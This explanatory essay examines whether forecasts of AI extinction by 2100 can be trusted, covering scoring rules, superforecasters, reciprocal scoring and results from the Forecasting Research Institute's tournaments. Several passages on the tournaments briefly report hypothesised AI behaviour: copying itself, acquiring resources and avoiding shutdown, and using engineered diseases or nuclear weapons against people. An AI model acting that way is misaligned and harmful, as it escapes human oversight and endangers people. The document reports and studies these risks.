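# Can forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 be trusted?

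## Why an extinction forecast cannot be scored in the usual way

Forecasts of AI extinction are estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will wipe out all or nearly all of humanity by some date, most often 2100. Researchers collect them from AI experts and from people with a record of good predictions, and the estimates range from well under 1% to more than 10%. People disagree about whether to trust them. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, tries to make such forecasts accountable, partly by rewarding forecasters for accurately predicting one another's answers. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers should not use these estimates because nobody can justify them. Both sides accept that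 waiting to see what happens, the usual way to check a forecast, is of little use here.

### What the number expresses

AI has never caused human extinction, so nobody can calculate the probability from how often it has happened. Any probability given for AI extinction is therefore subjective, meaning a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly a person expects an event, given what that person knows.

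A single probability does not show how much of a forecaster's uncertainty comes from randomness and how much from ignorance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the example of a six-sided die of which a player has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The player might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. The roll is random, but the player also doesn't know what is on the three hidden faces, so the true chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6. Lohn argues that ignorance accounts for much more of the uncertainty about AI risk than randomness does. One expert might answer 25% after seeing plenty of evidence, three-quarters of it pointing to safety, while another might answer 25% with almost no evidence either way. Any scoring method that uses only the number will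 give both experts the same score.

### Calibration and scoring rules

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. For example, about 80% of the events given an 80% chance should occur. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single forecast. If half the answers in a set of questions turn out to be "yes", someone who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Forecasting tournaments therefore use scoring rules that also reward forecasters for making that distinction.

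The most common is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, as *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, defines it, the score is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a constant answer of 50% earns 0.25. A forecaster who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives 0.32 for the same record, because many tournaments add the squared error on the "no" side as well. That doubles every score and makes 2 the worst possible.

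The logarithmic score looks only at f, the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Written as a penalty, it is

−ln(f)

which is 0 for a forecaster who gave the outcome 100% and grows without limit as f approaches zero.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability he or she believes. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p. The expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The last term does not depend on p, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q.

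The Brier and logarithmic rules treat rare events differently. If an event occurs that one forecaster gave 1% and another gave 0.01%, their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.9998, which are nearly the same even though the first forecaster rated the event a hundred times likelier. Their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend logarithmic rules for threats to humanity partly for this reason. A forecaster who calls an event impossible can recover under the Brier rule if it then occurs, but the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty that no later success can offset.

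### How repeated scoring found the superforecasters

A good score on a single question may be luck, so the method requires scoring forecasters on many questions. The largest demonstration of this method came from tournaments run between 2011 and 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community. Five university groups competed to forecast political and economic events most accurately. Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, won every year.

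Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed the project's first two years, in which 743 forecasters made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions. The questions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012, and whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of that January. On the scale that runs to 2, participants averaged 0.30, which was better than the 0.53 they would have earned by spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. To test whether the differences between people reflected skill, Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters on the first 25 questions to close. The two groups stayed an average of more than half a standard deviation apart over the remaining 174 questions, whereas the gap should have closed if the early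 leaders had merely been lucky.

Each year the project moved its most accurate 2% of forecasters, the superforecasters, into elite teams. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, they stayed highly accurate for two years running, rather than slipping back towards the average as a statistician would have expected. AI Impacts reports that about 70% kept their status from one year to the next. This is strong evidence of a lasting skill at this kind of question.

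The 199 questions, though, stayed open for an average of 109 days, and the longest for 418. IARPA also chose them for middling difficulty. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the question writers aimed for events they judged between 10% and 90% likely, since nobody learns much about skill from questions that everyone gets right. The record therefore contains very little about how superforecasters handle probabilities below 1%. Tetlock and his co-authors write that nobody has tested whether selection and training produce teams that can cope with tail risks, meaning risks from very unlikely events. They see sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, and they add that neither they nor their critics know at what point the benefit disappears.

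Longer-range forecasts have a discouraging record. In earlier work, Tetlock asked professionals to forecast political events up to five years ahead, such as whether apartheid would end without violence. Mellers and colleagues recall that these experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models, or even chance.

### What breaks down for extinction by 2100

The obvious problem is the long wait for a result. The *FAQ* of Metaculus, one of the main public forecasting sites, says that forecasters are scored once a question's outcome is known, and that scores measure skill better as they accumulate across many topics. Someone who forecast in 2022 that humanity would survive AI until 2100 must wait about 78 years for a score, some 68 times as long as the longest question in the first two years of the IARPA tournament. By then most of the forecasters will be dead, and the decisions the forecast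 might have guided will be long past. The delay also removes the feedback that forecasters learn from, whereas in the IARPA tournament they saw their scores change every time a question closed.

Waiting until 2100 would not be enough to score the forecast, because calibration is measured across many similar forecasts and AI extinction by 2100 is a single event. If it does not happen, that would not show that a 3% forecast was wrong, since the forecaster gave that outcome a 97% chance. Political forecasting has a milder form of the same problem. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, point out that analysts cannot watch thousands of versions of the Syrian civil war. But analysts can compare it with earlier civil wars, and a tournament can score a question about Syria along with hundreds of others.

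FRI's 2022 tournament counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction, so a few thousand people could in principle survive a "yes", but no forecasting institute would remain to score it. In practice, forecasters can receive a score only if the answer is "no", so the scoring rules no longer reward honest reporting. Suppose again that a forecaster believes q and reports p, but receives a Brier score only if humanity survives. The expected penalty is now (1 − q)p², which is smallest at p = 0 whatever the forecaster believes. A forecaster who believes the chance of extinction is 30% therefore does best by reporting zero. The logarithmic rule has the same defect. A prize payable in 2100 would encourage forecasters to report no risk, whether or not they believed it.

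### An example with 0.38% and 3%

This example assumes that everyone answers honestly, whatever their incentives. In FRI's 2022 tournament, the median forecast of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, nearly eight times as high. The two forecasts would be scored as follows.

| Forecast | Squared error if humanity survives | Logarithmic penalty if humanity survives | Squared error if it does not | Logarithmic penalty if it does not |
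|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.000014 | 0.004 | 0.992 | 5.57 |
| 3% | 0.0009 | 0.030 | 0.941 | 3.51 |

If humanity survives, the lower forecast scores better under both rules, but only slightly. The gap in squared error is about 0.0009. On a political question that resolves "yes", a forecaster who said 72% beats one who said 70% by 0.0116, about thirteen times as much, and even that gap is too small to rank them by.

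Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence for a forecast of 0.38% over one of 3%. The two forecasts give survival probabilities of 99.62% and 97%, so survival favours the lower one by a factor of 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03. Someone who had no preference between them in 2022 should, on seeing humanity survive to 2100, favour the lower one by about 50.7% to 49.3%. Roughly a hundred independent worlds would all have to face the same risk and survive to raise the factor to about 14.

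Surviving to the deadline would do little to show which forecast was better, even if the forecasts differed much more widely. Lohn cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a group of worried participants put it at 25%. If the deadline passed without a catastrophe, that would favour the sceptics by a factor of only 1.33. Extinction would be much stronger evidence, favouring the 3% forecast over the 0.38% forecast by nearly eight to one, but nobody would be left to record it.

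### Three things that "trusted" can mean

Some of the quarrel over these forecasts comes from people asking different things of them.

One question is whether a forecast's probability is close to right. This is hard to define for a single event, which will either happen or not. One workable definition is that a careful person with all the evidence available at the time would settle on a probability near the one stated. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the 2022 tournament, FRI's researchers acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can anticipate rare or unprecedented events (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

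An easier question is whose forecast to prefer, since superforecasters and AI experts might both be far off while one group is still the better guide. To choose between them, we would want evidence that skill on settled questions carries over to questions about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute has not found such evidence so far. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, that have known outcomes, found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk.

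The last question is whether a government may act on the number, which is partly a political matter. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this use of forecasts. They accept extinction forecasting as an academic activity and allow that companies may find it helpful, but they argue that a state that imposes burdens on people owes them an explanation, which a probability alone cannot provide. Tetlock and colleagues would instead have analysts supply the most accurate probabilities they can and policymakers decide how many false alarms to tolerate. They ask what a prudent American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. They also ask whether that president would have been more likely to act after seeing the briefers' track record, something no briefer has for AI extinction.

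## Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring avoids the problems of a prize payable in 2100 by changing what forecasters predict. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting people with strong forecasting records into two separate teams and asking both the same questions. Each member's pay depends on how close their answer is to the other team's median. The organisers can pay everyone as soon as both teams have answered, even if the question is about the next century or a policy that no government ever adopted. This method measures intersubjective accuracy, meaning skill at predicting what other forecasters will say.

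If pay falls with the squared distance from the other team's median, a forecaster earns most by answering with the median he or she expects, even when his or her own estimate is different. Someone who puts the chance of AI extinction at 30%, but expects the other team to settle on 3%, should answer 3%. So the method relies on forecasters arriving at their own best estimate when they try to predict the other team. Karger and colleagues reason that if the other team consists of skilled people trying to get the answer right, the best way to predict them is to work out the right answer. In a 2021 post on the proposal, *Mantic Monday 11/15*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, the choice people converge on when they have to match one another without conferring. He adds that everyone must know that the others are good, and must know that the others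 know it too, which is why the superforecasters' fame is useful.

The idea is old. In 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper beauty contest in which the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average reader's, so a sensible entrant ignores his own taste. In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, people give their own answer and guess how others will answer, and answers that prove more common than people expected score higher. Proxy scoring needs only the forecasts themselves and measures how far each one lies from the crowd's consensus. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports a test in which 175 people forecast 11 political, economic and public health events. Forecasters' proxy scores correlated at 0.66 with their Brier scores on the same questions and at 0.44 with their Brier scores on different ones.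 Closeness to the crowd is therefore a fair sign of skill on short-run questions, though it was slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than the best ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that proxy scoring assumes an unbiased consensus.

### Anna, Bob and Charlie

Paying people to agree can produce agreement on a bad answer. To show how, Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick online search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They cannot confer, and each wins a large prize if all three give the same answer and nothing otherwise.

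This game has three equilibria, meaning outcomes in which nobody can gain by changing only their own answer. The three forecasters can all say 0, all say 100 million, or all say 500 million. If Bob expects the others to say 0, doing any modelling and reporting the result would lose him the prize.

A few assumptions remove the two lazy equilibria. Suppose Anna always works hard, and Bob and Charlie know the group contains at least one such person, even if they don't know who. Suppose also that the prize is worth the effort, and that everyone expects all those who work hard to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the modelling themselves, so 500 million is the only equilibrium left. The same argument works for larger groups.

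These assumptions guarantee that everyone gives the answer that hard work leads to, even if that answer is wrong. If the standard pandemic models were all wrong in the same way and pointed to 900 million, the three would settle on 900 million and collect the same prize.

### The model and the effect of a shared error

The paper's formal model replaces the three fixed answers with a continuous one. Let θ be the true value, which nobody can observe, and let f be the forecast that a person submits. The average of everyone's forecasts is f̄. The forecaster chooses how much effort e to spend and receives a signal θᵢ, a private reading of the evidence. Signals follow a normal distribution centred on θ with variance 1/e, so harder work brings a reading that is probably closer to the truth. The forecaster's utility is

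U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where α measures how much the forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake, π is the size of the prize for being close to the others, and C(e) is the cost of the effort. The best forecast is a weighted average, which Karger and colleagues write out in the appendix to their 2022 report on existential risk:

f = [α/(α + π)] × E(θ | θᵢ) + [π/(α + π)] × E(f̄ | θᵢ)

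The two expectations are the forecaster's best guesses, given the signal, at the truth and at the average forecast. If the forecaster has no other information, the best guess at the truth is θᵢ. Other people's signals also scatter around the truth, so the best guess at their average is θᵢ too. The weighted average of the two guesses is therefore θᵢ, however large the prize, and the forecaster reports exactly what he or she has found.

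The prize also increases effort. When everyone reports honestly, a forecaster's expected squared distances from the truth and from the average are each 1/e, so expected utility is −(α + π)/e − C(e). Raising π increases the loss from imprecision, so forecasters work harder. Without the prize, the organiser couldn't increase effort this way, because nobody can observe θ and so nobody can pay forecasters for being close to it.

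All of this depends on the signals being centred on the truth. Suppose instead that every signal is off by the same amount b, perhaps because everyone has read the same flawed studies, and that nobody knows it. Each forecaster still reports θᵢ, so the average forecast becomes θ + b. Each forecast is as far from that average as before, because b appears in both and cancels out, so everyone receives the same prize as if b were zero. A bigger prize leads to more effort, which narrows the scatter of forecasts around θ + b but doesn't reduce b.

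If only one forecaster discovers the error, she does worse than the rest. Her best guess at the truth is θᵢ − b, but she still expects the others to average θᵢ, so the formula gives a forecast of θᵢ − αb/(α + π). If the prize matters to her nine times as much as the truth does, she corrects only a tenth of the error and still loses part of the prize. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe surrogate scoring, a relative of proxy scoring that assumes the consensus is biased and tries to model the bias, but AI extinction has no past outcomes from which to estimate it.

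### Study 1: a test against real outcomes

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions they could check. In early June 2021 they recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after excluding those who were inattentive, rushed or gave illogical answers. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the price of oil, the temperature in New York, the number of earthquakes worldwide and new Covid cases in India. For each quantity they gave a median and four other percentiles.

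The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. In the Brier group, $100 prizes went to the five people whose forecasts came closest to the real outcomes. In the reciprocal group, they went to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, the same prizes went to people chosen by lottery. The table gives median errors on a standardised scale, where lower is better and 0 is the control group's mean.

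| Group | People | Error of the median forecast | Error across all five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37.1 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41.5 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 43.8 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 134.5 |

On the main measure, the reciprocal and Brier groups scored about the same (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. On the full distribution, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (p = 0.03) but still beat the control group. The individual answers suggest that people treated the two tasks in much the same way. For new Covid cases in India, the reciprocal group's median was about 122,000 and the Brier group's was 118,000. The superforecasters whom the reciprocal group was trying to match said 75,000.

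This is good evidence that an incentive to match experts can motivate ordinary people about as well as an incentive to be right. It is weaker evidence that the method works for extinction. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for an accuracy prize, so the reciprocal group had a target tied to real events. When two teams make forecasts for 2100, each tries to match another team that is also trying to match someone. Study 1 also supplied a link to historical data with every question, which no organiser could do for AI extinction.

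### Study 2: agreement about Covid

For the second study, in the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two real teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records. They asked the forecasters how many Americans would die of Covid that year and the next, then how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 11 policies or either of two bundles of policies. The forecasters spent two weeks on the task, working alone for the first four days, and earned a bonus for estimates close to the other team's median.

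The teams ranked the policies in much the same order. The rank correlation between them was 0.83 for lives saved in 2020 (1 would mean identical rankings) and 0.85 for 2021, when the questions covered only five of the policies and bundles. A bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order came first in both years' estimates. Some of the ranking fits later research. The forecasters expected little from banning gatherings of more than 50 people, and a study of 114 European regions found that similar bans were among the weakest measures. But they rated the stay-at-home order the best single policy for 2020, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues answer that the order in their question was stricter than most of those that American states imposed.

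Even a perfect match with the research would have been hard to interpret. Alexander points out in *Mantic Monday 11/15* that a forecaster could find the best published paper on Covid policies and repeat its results. Two teams that did this would agree with each other and with the literature, but they would add no information of their own and would be wrong wherever the paper was wrong.

The forecasts of total deaths did badly when compared with the actual tolls. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual toll was just under 379,000. The forecasters had given a 25% chance of more than 333,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths and gave a 5% chance of more than 300,000, yet by the end of September the count was already close to 317,000. Two misses in one pandemic might be bad luck, and forecasters who misjudge the total can still rank policies correctly. Still,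 the study shows that agreement among forecasters is weak evidence of accuracy. The correlations of 0.83 and 0.85 show that a second team of similar people would probably give similar answers, but a shared error would produce the same correlations.

Of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes had not, and their answers differed from their beliefs by an average of about 15%. All seven said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Some also gave other reasons.

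### Answers to the objections, and what they leave open

Karger and colleagues foresaw several reasons forecasters might not give their honest best estimates. For example, a forecaster who thinks the other team is biased will shift her answer towards that bias. They propose using only people with strong records, so that forecasters no longer gain by adjusting for the other team's bias. Yet four of the 19 Covid forecasters, all of whom had strong records, said they had adjusted for a bias they suspected in the other team.

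Private information raises a similar problem, because a fact that the other team doesn't know doesn't help to predict that team's forecast. Three of the 19 in the Covid study said they had held back for this reason. The proposed solution is large teams that share what they find. If each person has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that a team of 50 misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For a team of 12, as in the Covid study, the chance is 28%. The paper cites theoretical work by Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen, which found that games of this kind draw out what the players know in common. If one person understands AI risk better than everyone else, the method is poorly suited to finding out what that person thinks.

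The authors suggest discouraging laziness by recruiting people who value their reputations, requiring visible contributions to team discussions, and holding a separate contest in which outside judges rate the written reasoning. They suggest discouraging collusion by keeping team membership anonymous, monitoring discussions, and using more than two teams. Alexander doubts that these precautions against collusion would stop a determined cheat, but thinks most tournaments function despite being open to cheating. Neither problem seems likely to make the method unworkable for a small group of well-known forecasters.

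Narayanan and Kapoor's objections in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* are harder to answer with better rules. They accept that reciprocal scoring has matched conventional scoring in some settings. But they argue that the case for the method assumes effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and they doubt that it does for AI extinction, where they see little evidence that could change anyone's mind. If they are right, e would no longer reduce the error in the model. Their objection concerns the evidence on AI risk, so it would count equally against any other way of scoring the forecasts. Neither study can test it, because both covered subjects on which forecasters could look up plenty of information.

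Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is specific to reciprocal scoring, which also depends on forecasters having no easier way to predict one another than to work out the answer. This was more plausible before FRI used the method in its 2022 tournament and published the median forecasts. They suggest that in a repeat, forecasters could start from the published median and adjust it slightly for recent news. The range of forecasts would narrow, which would look like growing agreement among experts even if nobody had learned anything. Seven of the surveyed Covid forecasters had already used their own team's median as a shortcut, which supports the worry. Anonymity and extra teams would not stop forecasters from using the published medians in the same way.

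In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues, who invented the method, call intersubjective measures a "silver standard" and advise treating them warily. They would trust such measures only where the measures have been shown to reduce noise, reduce bias or help predict real outcomes, and they warn that forecasts of all kinds become less accurate the further ahead they reach. They also recommend "shadowing", in which forecasters give their own forecast of an event and separately predict what the other team will say, so that the organisers can see where the two differ.

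### LEAP and the 23% dispute

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a later project of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), relies mainly on questions whose answers will be known within a few years. It repeatedly surveys more than 300 AI experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. It began in June 2025, published its first results that November and is due to run until 2028. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave, by which time panellists were updating forecasts they had made in the first.

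One question in the first wave used the panel itself as the judge. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose each as the best match for reality. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures on its own. The experts' average answer for that scenario was 23%, which FRI's report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

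Critics objected online that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think that candidate almost certain to win. The two numbers can differ a good deal on the LEAP question too. A panellist might believe there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expect 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 10%, or about 28%. That is the best answer under squared-error scoring, which LEAP used. Under absolute-error scoring, the best answer would have been 10%. The expected share is sure to equal the probability only if the whole panel is certain to choose correctly.

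FRI's researchers defended the design by arguing that people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, and that a vote of the panel gives FRI an answer it can score. They also trusted the panel as a whole more than any one member. A panellist stubborn enough to call any outcome "rapid" could still usefully predict what his colleagues would say. But the researchers accepted that the report had misdescribed the result, and they corrected the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

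The correction fixed the description, but what the experts believed is still unclear. At least one panellist said he had misread the question, and others may have too, so the 23% probably mixes predicted vote shares with plain probabilities. Asking for both numbers, as the 2022 report had recommended, would have kept the two separate.

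## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and how its forecasts have fared

The forecasts of 0.38% and 3% come from FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. FRI recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate change, while 15 studied long-run threats in general. Some FRI posts swap the totals, giving 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, including an overview of the AI forecasts that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. But that overview also reports answers from 88 superforecasters, so there must have been more than 80.

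### Stages and prizes

Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, explained the tournament's design in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts and revised their forecasts. Next, FRI merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Everyone forecast extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions. They wrote more than five million words explaining their answers.

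Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and the winners received cash prizes. For the shorter-run questions, FRI set money aside to pay accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. For dates after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant gave a personal forecast and then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Only the predictions could earn a bonus. The medians that FRI publishes are mostly medians of the personal forecasts, which participants had no financial reason to shift towards the crowd or to get right.

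### Who joined and who left

FRI contacted AI companies, university departments and organisations working on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied, and analysts picked those with the most expertise. Karger calls the result a convenience sample. About 42% of the experts, against 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many people regard AI as a leading threat. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working on existential risk. People who already believe a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of it, so the expert median is probably higher than it would have been among AI researchers in general.

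Karger points out that selection could also have skewed the groups in other ways. The most worried experts may have been too busy to spend four months on a tournament. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so those who joined may have been more worried than superforecasters usually are.

About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger considers this a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds. He worries less about the final medians, because the people who stayed changed their forecasts little and he thinks those who left would have done the same.

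### The forecasts

An AI catastrophe here means AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The medians were as follows.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
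| AI extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Individual answers varied far more than the medians. Seven participants, six of them superforecasters, gave AI extinction by 2100 a probability of exactly zero. Among everyone else, the middle 90% of forecasts ranged from about one in a million to about 37%. The two groups' medians differed only eightfold, so most of the disagreement must lie within the groups. For example, the superforecasters' answers for 2030 had a median of 0.0001% but a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points, so at least one of them must have answered several per cent.

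The two groups disagreed much less about how capable AI would become than about its effects. The median AI expert expected a system with a long list of advanced capabilities by 2046, and the median superforecaster by 2060. But AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. In the written arguments that Hadshar summarises, sceptics stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, including millions of people in remote places, and expected regulators and developers to keep AI away from critical systems. Worried participants answered that an AI might use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, that people would be tempted to hand over control for the sake of efficiency, and that one success would be enough.

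Experts were no gloomier than superforecasters about extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, which both groups put at about 0.004%. Karger takes this as a sign that the gap on AI is not just a general difference in how the groups handle small probabilities. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. These people may have concluded that the world is fragile, or they may just be pessimistic by temperament, and Karger doubts that the data can distinguish the two.

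### Why so few people changed their minds

Between the tournament's first and last stages, the superforecasters' median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger puts little weight even on this narrowing, because news during the tournament may have caused it.

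Poor debate may partly explain this. Karger followed the discussions and found some excellent and others childish. In some exchanges, an expert cited the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. Some participants later complained that written comments, often answered a week late, were a bad way to resolve complicated disagreements.

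In the 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation. They argue that the stalemate is easier to understand if participants were not carefully weighing faint clues about the distant future but looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which people do more freely when they will never be embarrassed by the result. As support, they found that strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. The difference between long-run and short-run forecasts is weak evidence, because anyone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is much more capable would show the same pattern. That expectation does not so easily explain why they misjudged other people's views.

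The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a more intensive debate, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), among 22 people it chose because they disagreed strongly. The 11 sceptics included nine superforecasters, and the 11 worried participants were experts whom the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in effective altruism had recommended. Over eight weeks in 2023 they read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which here included a permanent collapse of civilisation, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments had not caused their changes.

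By the end each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding is an unlikely cause of their disagreement. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of it. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds, but the answer to one of the best was expected to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. That question was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger recalls that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if it happened.

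The disagreement was largely about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group). The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction or other severe harm, such as a major fall in population, within the next thousand years. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

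### The best predictors of other people's forecasts

If skill at predicting other people's forecasts is a sign of good judgement, the tournament's results support the lower estimates. Hadshar reports that the 16 superforecasters in the top fifth of their group on reciprocal scoring had a median forecast of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100. The top fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24%, less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts. For AI catastrophe, the medians were 1.82% for the top superforecasters and 3% for the top experts.

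That group of experts had only five people, so the 0.24% is the third-highest answer among them. Hadshar also explains that the superforecasters' advantage came from being better than experts at predicting superforecasters' forecasts, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, and this familiarity may account for their higher scores. An expert who thinks like a superforecaster would have a similar advantage, whether or not the superforecasters are right.

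### Percentages and odds

FRI also surveyed the public, and the results raise doubts about how well anyone can express a very small probability. A sample of 912 college graduates gave a median of 2% for AI extinction by 2100, between the superforecasters' median and the experts'. FRI then showed the same group ten examples of known probabilities, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn will become US president, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median for AI extinction fell to 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000.

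FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so either change could have caused the drop. When it later removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have been using the bottom of the scale to mean "very unlikely", in which case neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million measures a belief with any precision.

Karger said in September 2024 that FRI had not yet repeated the test on superforecasters or experts. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the announcement of the results, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because many experts already had a number in mind and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems reasonable, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still be a factor of 600, far more than the gap between 0.38% and 3%.

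### The first 38 results

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) found that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields scored almost the same overall on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. On AI, however, superforecasters and experts both expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

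| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
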